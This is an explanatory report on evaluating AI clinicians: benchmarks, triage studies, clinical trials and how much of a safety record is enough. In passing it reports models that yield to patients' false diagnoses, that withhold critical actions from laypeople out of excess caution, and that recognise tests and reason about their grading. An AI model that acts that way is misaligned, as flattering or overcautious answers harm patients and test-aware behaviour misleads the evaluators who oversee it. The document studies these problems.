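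In the scenario pairs that Gringras audited action by action, models included 13.1 percentage points fewer of the critical actions that safety training might discourage when the person asking was a layperson. Other critical actions showed no significant difference. Gringras designed the scenarios to bring critical actions into conflict with safety training, and the two versions differed in wording as well as in who was asking. Gringras compares the behaviour with defensive medicine. In a 2005 survey, 93% of 824 Pennsylvania physicians in high-risk specialties admitted to practising it.

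A good doctor also asks about what the patient has not mentioned. According to *LiveMedBench* (2026), even top models often give advice without first asking for missing information. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) tested 12 models on errors that AI had already made and medical experts had confirmed. The best model correctly answered 9 of 14 questions about checks that should come before treatment, and 3 of 9 about urgency.

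### Patients who insist, and patients who differ

*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) recounts the case of Joe Riley, an elderly man with leukaemia. In 2025 a chatbot convinced him that he had a rare complication and that his oncologist's treatment would make it worse, so he refused the treatment. His son consulted two doctors who had written a study that the chatbot cited and misdescribed, and both contradicted the chatbot. Riley eventually agreed to the treatment, but too late, and he died of the cancer.

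The researchers tested nine models on 1,391 cases. After each model gave its diagnosis, a simulated patient insisted on a different one for three turns without adding any symptoms. The models adopted the patient's mistaken diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when it was a plausible alternative to the right one. Two current models that are free to use adopted these plausible alternatives less often, Claude Sonnet 5 in 10.7% of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. When the patient insisted on a disease that the researchers had made up, Gemma-3-27B accepted it in half of the conversations and Claude Sonnet 5 never did.

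Agreeableness does not fully explain these results, because almost any pushback seems able to change a model's diagnosis. Patients who voiced doubt without naming a disease changed the leading diagnosis more often than most patients who named one. GPT-5.6 Luna dropped its first diagnosis in 41.5% of the conversations about plausible alternatives, usually for a disease the patient had not mentioned.

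Doctors give in to insistent patients too, and Manoranjan and colleagues tested no doctors. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) suggests that models may give in more easily because, unlike doctors, they face no professional or legal consequences. Users have also deliberately manipulated medical chatbots.

Advice can also vary with the patient's social group. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises an experiment by Omar and colleagues, who gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in how they described the patient's background. The models recommended a mental health assessment about six or seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other patients, and advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* examines Chinese models. For a case of panic attacks, one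 of them, Qwen, included the experts' preferred diagnosis in its top three in 98.3% of answers when the patient had little education, and in 30.8% when the patient was highly educated.

Doctors have such biases too, but they are harder to measure. A hospital can give a model 32 versions of one case and compare the answers, whereas a doctor would soon recognise the case.

Models may also do worse with patients unlike those in their training data. A doctor who moves abroad also meets unfamiliar patients, but knows about the move. *LiveMedBench* found that models did better in common fields such as gastroenterology than in niche surgical ones, probably because more training data exists for common conditions. *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (2026) found that language matters too, so good results in English may not hold for patients who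 write in another language.

### The same name, a different model

A doctor's habits usually change slowly, but a company can replace a model overnight under the same model name. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) define a silent update as an undisclosed change that materially affects how a system behaves towards users. It may be a new model, or the old one with new instructions or a new safety filter. Of the nine AI companies they examined, only two published a central list of which version each general model name currently refers to. None gave outsiders a way to verify that users get the same model that the company tested for safety.

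Chatbots' medical answers change over time. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* tested three chatbots on the same 12 scenarios in April 2024 and March 2025. Gemini changed its answer in seven, Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four. Some new answers were closer to medical guidelines and others were further away. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found that the share of answers to medical questions that carried a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022, a figure based on only one model, to 0.97% in 2025.

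An update can also make an AI model fail on cases it used to get right, even as its average accuracy improves. Doctors rarely lose the ability to diagnose a familiar condition after taking a course. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examines models that judge how relevant search results are, which is not a medical task. One upgrade raised overall accuracy, yet the new version got 5.7% of the items wrong that the old one had got right.

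Researchers can lose track of the changes too. Zhang (2026), in *Same Name, Moving Target*, criticises a review of AI in mental health care for ignoring them. During the period the review covered, "GPT-4" referred to several versions that behaved differently.

### Human failings that AI avoids

Unlike doctors, AI models do not get tired, so they are as accurate at the end of a night shift as at the start. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a survey of 6,695 physicians in which those with burnout or fatigue were more likely to report a major error. It also cites evidence that doctors give too much weight to diagnoses they have seen recently. If each consultation starts afresh, the previous patient does not affect a model's answer.

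A model does not forget a rare disease after ten years without seeing a case, as a doctor might, but it may retain outdated knowledge. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) describes answers that repeated superseded guidelines or mixed old advice with new.

Human clinicians also differ from one another, as the two Swiss internists did when they disagreed about 48 patients' records. Two patients who consult the same version of a model get the same level of skill, whether they live near a teaching hospital or in a town with one doctor, but they may not get the same answer, because models often change their recommendations for an identical case.

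If doctors and models fail on different cases, each can catch some of the other's errors. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison on 2,133 written cases in which models' errors overlapped less with those of physicians than with those of other models. A doctor and a model together could be safer than either alone, but only while the doctor keeps judging independently.

### When one mistake reaches everyone

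Suppose two doctors each misdiagnose 1 case in 100, and their errors are independent. Both will be wrong in only 1 case in 10,000. When just one is wrong, they disagree, and a patient who sees both knows to ask further. If the patient instead consults one model twice, and it has the same error rate and repeats its mistakes, both answers will be wrong in 1 case in 100. The second consultation catches no errors, and the agreement may reassure the patient even when the diagnosis is wrong.

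Real second opinions fall between these extremes. Two doctors' errors are not fully independent, because a confusing case is likely to confuse them both. Amoei and colleagues show the same problem for a doctor and a model, using an imaginary hospital where the doctors are wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases. When the hospital checks 1,000 cases, it finds that both were wrong in 1.5%, about twice as many. A model does not repeat every mistake either, though GPT-6.2 Astra nearly did on the questions in *Humanity's First Exam*.

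Switching to another company's model may help less than patients expect. All seven systems in *ClinEdge* failed the same 11 of the 32 cases, and on 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases most of them chose the same wrong option. Sharma and colleagues had picked cases that any model was likely to get wrong, which must explain some of the overlap. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found shared errors in a broader comparison, with more overlap between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. Better models may therefore catch fewer of one another's mistakes. A second model still helped in the NOHARM tests, where plans scored 2.6 points higher when a model reviewed another model's advice than when it reviewed its own.

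Correlated error also changes how harm is spread. Suppose 10,000 people a year develop an unusual form of a disease, and 1 doctor in 100 would miss it. If each patient sees a different doctor, about 100 get the wrong diagnosis. If one model advises all 10,000 and has a 1% chance of a blind spot for this form, the expected number is still 100, but either everyone gets the wrong diagnosis or no one does. If everyone does, consulting the model again helps none of them.

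Critics have similarly worried that if employers and lenders all use one algorithm, it could shut the same people out everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that a single algorithm makes such exclusion more likely. The medical example partly supports them, because the average harm is the same either way, but patients who can get an independent second opinion might escape the error.

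A shared fault also has the advantage that one correction can reach everyone. If the company finds and removes the blind spot, all of the next year's 10,000 patients benefit. To get the same result with doctors, someone would have to retrain the one in a hundred who would miss the disease, and nobody knows who they are.

Such corrections can be fast. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update of 25 April 2025 that made ChatGPT noticeably more eager to please. It validated users' doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI acknowledged that this could be a risk to mental health. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

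However, the correction may be incomplete. In January 2026, Google removed its AI summaries for certain searches about liver tests after The Guardian found them misleading. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* reported that slightly reworded searches still brought up summaries. A company that corrects a medical model therefore needs to test the correction with many wordings and recheck the cases that the old version got right.

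## Can an examination show that an AI clinician is competent?

Doctors must pass examinations to practise, and a regulator could demand the same of an AI clinician. Developers already test their models on medical questions, and these tests have become much more like consultations since 2022. But a high score only justifies letting a system advise patients if the score predicts how those patients will fare.

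### From licensing questions to simulated patients

The early tests used multiple-choice questions in the style of the USMLE. In the best-known set, MedQA, each question describes a patient and offers several answers, and the score is the percentage that the model gets right. Google's Med-PaLM exceeded the usual pass mark of about 60% in late 2022. The best models now score well above 90%, so the test is no longer useful for comparing them.

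Patients don't arrive with a list of possible answers. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI developed with 262 physicians and released in 2025. The news site The Decoder reports that the scoring uses 48,000 criteria and that a language model, GPT-4.1, checks which of them an answer meets. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with one another.

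Each criterion is worth a set number of points, negative for harmful content, and an answer's score is the points it earns divided by the most it could earn. Suppose a question about chest pain has one criterion worth 10 points, for telling the user to call an ambulance, and five worth 5 points each, for qualities such as plain language and asking about other symptoms. An answer that meets all but the first earns 25 of 35 points, or 71%, even though it omits the most important advice. Averaging scores over many conversations can hide bad answers in the same way. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain*, models' worst-case performance on HealthBench was a third lower than their average.

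OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for four versions of the test. Of these, HealthBench Hard contains 1,000 difficult conversations, HealthBench Consensus uses only criteria that several physicians agreed on, and HealthBench Professional covers questions that clinicians ask.

| Test (score out of 100, adjusted for length) | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
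| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

OpenAI believes the original HealthBench is approaching a noise ceiling, where the remaining differences between models mostly reflect chance and inconsistent grading. OpenAI now recommends HealthBench Professional instead. Long answers tend to meet more criteria, so on that test OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so its original score of 68.2 was reduced by 3.5 points.

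The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7 on HealthBench Professional, while GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's version for medical professionals. The physicians' score doesn't mean that doctors usually give poor answers, because the test was weighted toward difficult conversations. About a third of the examples came from physicians looking for models' weaknesses, and the hardest conversations were over-represented by a factor of 3.5, according to Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*. OpenAI also built the test, and its own product scored highest.

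OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports a similar result from a direct comparison. A panel of physicians rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant above answers that other physicians had written, and found that the model missed fewer warning signs. The panel judged only the text, however, and could not see what a patient would do after reading it.

Other rankings put different models first. Artificial Analysis' *Healthcare & Medical Index* scores Claude Opus 5.5 at 61, Claude Fable 5.1 at 58 and GPT-6 Astra at 52. Only 40% of the index comes from health questions, and much of the rest measures office work, reading long documents and using software, so the top-scoring model isn't necessarily the best diagnostician. Neither OpenAI's table nor these three scores cover the newer GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

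Some recent tests require the model to diagnose a patient by asking questions. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) turns records from MIMIC-IV, a database of real hospital patients, into case descriptions and gives each one to a language model that plays the patient. The AI clinician starts with only the main complaint and asks questions, which the simulated patient may answer only from the record. The AI then suggests diagnoses, advises the patient and predicts how urgent the case is. In one version of the test, GPT-5.2 played both clinician and patient and also judged the results. If GPT-5.2 misunderstands a symptom, it may do so in all three roles, and the test would miss the error.

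### What a score has to predict

A test is valid for a purpose if its scores support the conclusion people draw from them. When a test is used to decide whether an AI system may practise, the conclusion is that patients who rely on the system will do at least as well as they would have without it. A good score supports this only if the model does equally well on new cases and with patients who describe their symptoms badly, and if those patients then understand and follow the advice. Researchers have checked these conditions together for doctors by comparing their examination scores with their patients' deaths, but most of the evidence on AI covers only one condition at a time.

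In *Do I Trust the AI?*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked 37 physicians to rate several models' analyses of clinical cases, to see whether benchmark scores match doctors' opinions. Models with higher benchmark scores got better ratings, but the gains shrank as the scores rose. Benchmarks may therefore be better for ruling out poor models than for choosing among good ones.

An exam score can also overstate what a model knows, and small changes to the questions can expose this. In 2025 Suhana Bedi and colleagues took 68 questions from MedQA and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A candidate who had worked out the diagnosis should notice that it was missing. All six models tested did worse, by about 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 38 for Llama 3.3-70B. Llama's large drop suggests that it had often picked the most familiar option without working out the answer.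 However, people might also find the altered questions harder, and all six models are now old.

Multiple-choice tests can also understate how good a model's advice is. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* tested five models on a case of severe asthma, 25 times in each of two formats. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose emergency care in only 10 of 75 answers when they had to pick a letter from A to D, but recommended it all 75 times when they could answer in their own words. The other two, both Claude models, were right every time in both formats.

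### When members of the public use the model

The most direct test of whether a model's exam scores predict how well it helps users is a randomised study by Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Between August and October 2024, they asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine themselves in medical scenarios, such as being a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches and their own knowledge.

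When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

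Information got lost in both directions. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, well below their rate when given the full scenario. Users then often failed to pick it out. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Users' final answers were hardly better, with 38.7% of the conditions correct. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

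The two usual kinds of test, exam questions and simulated patients, did not predict these results. In several scenarios, users scored below 20% even though the models scored above 80% on MedQA questions about the same conditions. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with simulated patients, who named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases. The simulated patients' scores for naming conditions had no relationship to the participants' scores, so they did not show which scenarios people would find hard.

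The participants were not ill, and people with real symptoms might try harder, or do worse if they were frightened. The models are also several generations old. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 Instant is better at asking for relevant context, which might have helped the users who left out details. But the 2024 models could already identify the conditions, so more medical knowledge won't necessarily close the gap. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with current models and real users.

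### Triage by chatbots in 2026

Later studies of triage, the decision about how urgently someone needs care, used newer models but no human users. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested the service OpenAI had launched in January. They wrote 60 cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race or a relative's reassurance. The 51.6% failure rate in emergencies that they reported was based on only four written cases.

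Those four cases covered two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. In a separate set of 128 answers about textbook emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis, ChatGPT Health never underrated the urgency.

*Evaluation format* reran the same four cases on six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. When the cases kept their original wording and the models had to answer with a letter, they underrated the urgency in 17% of answers. The rate was 21% when the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient might but still required a letter, and 50% when they also let the models answer freely.

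Much of the 50% came from the scale. It offered "emergency department now" and "within 24–48 hours" but nothing in between, so advice to see someone today, and to go to the emergency department if a reading was high, counted as a failure. In 60% of all the free answers, the advice depended on something the patient had yet to check or report, and the test ended before the patient could reply. The answer key was also doubtful. A physician who reviewed 15 disputed answers without seeing the scores chose an urgency within the official range for only 6.

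The missing crisis warnings in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study are harder to blame on the format. When a 27-year-old wrote that they had thought about taking a lot of pills, ChatGPT Health showed a banner with a crisis line in all 16 versions, but it never did so when the same message included normal blood results.

In July 2026, Xiao, Liao and colleagues put 150 questions about breathing problems to three chatbots, as reported in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026). The chatbots answered in their own words, and respiratory physicians graded the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. Of the 50 questions that called for emergency care, ChatGPT-5.5 underrated the urgency of 8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. Here too, each conversation had only one turn, and no doctors answered the same questions.

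None of these triage studies covers GPT-6 Astra or anything newer. Ramaswamy's team plans to test updated versions of ChatGPT Health, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

### The case for examinations

Despite these problems, examinations have advantages that other evidence lacks. They put no patient at risk. A hospital can rerun the same cases after every update to check for new errors, whereas doctors could not be made to resit their boards every month. An examination for AI can also include thousands of cases of rare diseases, far more than a human candidate would face. Examiners can also change one detail at a time, which is how Ramaswamy and colleagues discovered that normal blood results made the crisis banner disappear.

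A bad score can be informative even when a good one is not. If a system misses a heart attack in a clear and complete description, it will probably not do better with a patient who describes the pain badly. Penn LDI describes a proposal that would require an AI to match the median human score on the USMLE. That would keep out weak systems, but the leading models would probably pass easily.

A good score is also less convincing if the model has seen the questions before. Developers train models on text from the internet, and MedQA and HealthBench are public, so a model may remember an answer instead of working it out. Developers can also improve a model on the qualities that a test rewards without improving it much elsewhere. OpenAI guards against this with private tests. It found that gains on HealthBench Professional predicted gains on the private tests much better than gains on older versions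 of HealthBench did.

A model can recognise that it is taking a test even if the questions have been kept secret. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model sometimes reasons about how its work will be graded, and treats such awareness as a limitation of the company's alignment tests. Those weren't medical tests, but many medical tests would be easy to recognise because they list exact blood values and ask for a letter from A to D, which few patients do. If a model takes more care when it recognises a test, its score will overstate how well it treats patients. Human candidates may also take more care in front of an examiner, but their supervisors in residency see how they normally work.

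### An examination designed for AI

Suppose a company wants permission to offer a chatbot that tells adults with breathing problems how soon they need care. An independent body could examine it on 500 cases taken from patient records newer than the model's training data. The examiners would keep the cases secret and replace them after use, because running a case on the company's computers reveals it to the company. Several doctors would separately decide what range of advice was acceptable for each case, and the examiners would drop any case the doctors could not agree on.

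The examiners would test the finished product, with its instructions and safety filters, since the underlying model may behave differently without them. They would also need the company to certify which version they were testing, since Xiao and colleagues, for example, could confirm only the model name on the screen.

Each case would come in four wordings: a precise account, a rambling one, one in which a relative insists that nothing is wrong, and one with reassuring but irrelevant test results. The chatbot would be given each wording four times, each in a new conversation, for a total of 16 conversations per case and 8,000 overall.

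In half of the cases, the opening message would leave out a fact that changes the right answer, and the chatbot would learn it only by asking. For example, the patient's inhaler might have stopped working. Doctors would write the patient's replies in advance, as *Evaluation format* recommends, so that the result did not depend on how another model played the patient. The chatbot might tell the patient to go to hospital if their oxygen reading is low. The script would then supply the reading, and the conversation would continue.

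For each case, the doctors would also list the errors that could seriously harm the patient. The chatbot would pass a case only if it made none of these errors in any of the 16 conversations. The examiners would have to fix the number of conversations beforehand, because each extra one is another chance to fail. Emergencies would have their own pass mark, so good answers about coughs could not make up for missed asthma attacks. The exam would also limit false alarms, since a chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would never miss an emergency. The examiners could set the pass marks by having 16 doctors take a sample of the cases under the same rules, with each doctor holding one of the 16 conversations per case.

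In the last part, several hundred members of the public, including older people and people who are not fluent in English, would each act out a case using either the chatbot or whatever they would normally use. The examiners would score what each person decided to do, regardless of what the chatbot had written. Such a trial need not be slow or expensive. Bean and colleagues collected their data in about eight weeks and paid participants £2.25 each, or roughly £3,000 for all 1,298. The company could rerun the automated part after every update and repeat the user trial whenever it replaced the underlying model.

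These participants would still be healthy people pretending to be short of breath. Someone who is really struggling to breathe may type less, skip the chatbot's questions or refuse to believe that they can safely stay at home.

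## How much of a track record would be enough?

Besides examinations, anyone deciding whether to trust an AI clinician eventually needs a track record, meaning documented results from a known number of real cases. Several trials have begun to provide one. Some measured what happened to patients, but others measured only whether experts liked or agreed with the AI's work.

### A hundred patients in Boston

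AMIE is Google's experimental chatbot for taking a patient's history and suggesting diagnoses. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it at a Boston primary care practice, with funding from Google's parent company, Alphabet. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with urgent care appointments typed their symptoms to AMIE up to five days beforehand. A physician watched each conversation by video link, ready to stop it if the patient seemed at risk. AMIE told patients what the diagnosis might be, and the clinic sent each transcript to the patient's doctor before the appointment.

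No supervisor had to stop a conversation, though one corrected AMIE for saying that a patient's past surgery was still to come. Eight weeks later, the researchers read the records of the 98 patients who had kept their appointments and settled on a final diagnosis for each. AMIE's list had included that diagnosis in 88 cases (90%), and its first suggestion had been right in 55 (56%). No test had confirmed the final diagnosis in 52 cases, so if AMIE suggested the wrong disease and the doctor agreed, the study could have counted the mistake as a success.

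Physicians who did not know which plans came from AMIE rated its diagnoses and the safety of its plans about the same as the doctors', but found the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective. The doctors had the advantage of examining the patients and receiving AMIE's notes. Because every patient used AMIE, the study cannot show whether using it made anyone better or worse off.

### One tool, two results

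At Penda Health's clinics in and around Nairobi, most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a year's internship. Penda's tool AI Consult, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, checks the officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must acknowledge a red warning but can then ignore it.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on nearly 40,000 visits after Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its officers. Physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI funded the study, helped to analyse it and selected the physicians. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared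 with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then tested how almost the same tool affected patients' outcomes, with funding from the Gates Foundation. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* calls this one of the first randomised trials anywhere to test generative AI's effect on patients' outcomes. In the trial, 103 clinical officers treated 9,691 patients with or without the tool. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or had an adverse event such as a missed diagnosis. Six Kenyan family physicians judged the cases without knowing which group each patient was in.

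Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower in the AI group, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group and 9% of the control group.

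Reviewers again preferred the records of officers who had the tool. Better records may lead to better health, but too slowly or too rarely to show up in two weeks. A tool that prompts officers to write fuller notes could also improve the notes more than the care, so even careful ratings of records can't replace measuring patients' outcomes.

The trial also provides little evidence of how GPT-4o would perform alone. Reviewers examined 1,000 of its red warnings and judged 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The officers followed only 195 of the 1,000 in full, so they may have disregarded a lot of good advice along with some bad advice.

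Agweyu and colleagues cite two other randomised trials published in 2026, one of a chatbot for patients moving from primary care to a specialist and one of a primary care chatbot designed with the local community. Brodeur and colleagues describe research in which talking to a language model before seeing a specialist made the consultation more efficient. Greater efficiency helps a busy hospital, but it is not evidence that the patients recovered better.

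### Prescribing, breast screening and eye disease

The closest thing to an autonomous prescriber in a published trial is daGOAT, an algorithm from Tianjin, China. It was used for patients at risk of graft-versus-host disease, in which the donor's immune cells attack the patient's body after a transplant of blood-forming cells. daGOAT used laboratory data to predict which patients were at high risk of a severe attack and prescribed them ruxolitinib to prevent it. LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) write in *The Clinician's Veto* that they know of no other published prospective trial of autonomous prescribing.

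However, doctors could veto daGOAT's prescriptions. *Factors Affecting the Receptiveness of Chinese Internists and Surgeons* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2025), written by daGOAT's developers, defines an AI prescription as one that takes effect automatically once a physician considers it safe, reasonable and economical. If the trial worked that way, daGOAT was a supervised system. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Prevention of Severe Acute Graft-versus-host Disease in Adult Patients* names the developers' hospital as the sponsor. The registration details on Syfrah list one site and no randomised comparison, so it is unclear whether patients who took the drug and stayed well would have stayed well without it.

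The strongest evidence comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI support. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the software scored each mammogram in the AI group from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

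Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They counted interval cancers, which are cancers not found at screening but diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group screened without it. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. A Swedish cancer charity, regional cancer centres and the government funded the study. An interval cancer is a real outcome that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the software, although a radiologist still read every image.

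A more recent trial, ScreenTrustMRI, gave extra MRI scans to women whose mammograms looked clear but whom an AI system rated as high-risk. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that "early detection failure" was more than five times less common among those who had the scan than among those who did not. The AI had selected both groups, so the result supports scanning the women it selects but does not show that another way of selecting them would work less well.

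LumineticsCore, the eye-screening system that American regulators authorised in 2018, has the longest record of any autonomous tool, though its task is narrow. In the manufacturer-funded trial behind that decision, Michael Abràmoff and colleagues tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. It caught about 87% of those with more than mild eye disease and correctly cleared about 91% of the rest. The trial compared its results with those of expert graders who had more detailed images, so it measured agreement with experts, not whether patients kept their sight. The eight years of use since then add to the record only if someone checks on the people the system cleared, because a person with early disease may notice nothing for years.

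### What a clean record can prove

Suppose an AI clinician has decided n cases and harmed nobody. If the true chance of harm in each case is p, the chance of getting through one case safely is 1 − p. If the cases are independent, the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the luckier the system must have been. By convention, statisticians look for the value of p at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

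(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So np is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

If no harm occurs in a number of cases, the upper limit on the true rate of harm, at 95% confidence, is about 3 divided by that number. AMIE had no safety stops in 100 conversations, so the true rate of safety stops could still be as high as about 3%, or 1 in 33. Showing that a system harms fewer than 1 patient in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without any harm.

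If one patient comes to harm, the requirement rises to about 47,000 cases, and with two, to about 63,000. Even a system twice as safe as required will probably fail at the first attempt, because a system that harms 1 patient in 20,000 has a 78% chance of harming at least one in the first 30,000. A company should therefore plan to collect many more cases than the formula gives.

A model can also have a blind spot despite a clean record. If 1 patient in 50,000 has a condition that the model always misses, there is a 55% chance that none of the first 30,000 patients has it.

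### No worse than a doctor

A non-inferiority trial can compare an AI clinician with doctors directly. It tests whether the AI is worse than the doctors by more than a margin the researchers fix in advance. They calculate a plausible range for the difference, and the AI passes if even the worst value in that range is within the margin.

A trial that finds no significant difference is not enough to show that an AI tool is safe. In the Kenyan trial, 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or were hospitalized. The odds of these events could plausibly be anywhere from 70% lower to 94% higher with the tool, so it might prevent most of them or nearly double them. Agweyu and colleagues warn against reading the result as proof of equal safety. For treatment failure, the plausible range extended to only 8% worse with the tool, which would pass many non-inferiority tests. But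 they had not set a margin for how much worse would be acceptable, and anyone who sets one after seeing the results can choose one that the tool will meet.

The Swedish researchers did set a margin of 20%. The rate of interval cancers in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the group with radiologists alone, with a plausible range from 0.65 to 1.18. The AI passed because 1.18 is below 1.20. If both groups had had the same number of interval cancers, the range would have reached about 1.34 and the AI would have failed, even with more than 100,000 women in the trial.

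The precision of a safety comparison depends mainly on how many harmful events occur, and hardly at all on how many patients do well. If an AI is exactly as safe as doctors, researchers need about 470 harmful events in each group to have an 80% chance of showing that it is no more than 20% worse. The rarer the harm, the more patients they must enrol to see that many.

| Rate of harm with doctors | Patients per group to rule out a rate 20% higher | Patients per group to rule out a doubled rate |
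|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 23,000 | 1,600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 470,000 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.7 million | 330,000 |

A regulator could accept the wider margin for rare harms, but would then risk approving a system considerably more dangerous than a doctor. Agweyu and colleagues considered extending their trial to measure hospital admissions and deaths, but decided against it after simulations suggested they would need more than 100,000 patients.

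Trials can be large enough where a national programme already exists. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) describes a £10 million study that is due to include nearly 700,000 women over three years. If the women were split evenly between two groups and interval cancers were as common as in Sweden, each group would have about 600 interval cancers, enough for a 20% margin. But for harms that affect 1 patient in 10,000, most of the evidence will probably have to come from routine use, and that evidence is easier to spoil.

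### What spoils a record

The 30,000 cases must all have known outcomes. Korom and colleagues had follow-up data for only about 39% of patients. At that rate, only 11,700 of 30,000 clean cases would count, and the upper limit would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 3,900. Even that is optimistic, because follow-up calls are more likely to miss patients who have died or are in another hospital. Agweyu and colleagues did much better by calling every day until someone answered, and lost track of only 90 patients. But two weeks of follow-up is too short to discover most missed cancers.

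A record may also consist mostly of easy cases. The Boston study excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and anyone who needed emergency care. AMIE never had to send a patient to an emergency department, so the study did not test whether it would do so in time.

An AI that takes only easy cases can look safer than doctors when it is not. Suppose doctors harm 1 patient in 10,000 in easy cases and 1 in 500 in hard ones, and a tenth of their cases are hard. Overall, they harm about 2.9 patients in 10,000. An AI that takes only easy cases and harms 2 patients in 10,000 seems safer, but its rate of harm is twice that of doctors in easy cases.

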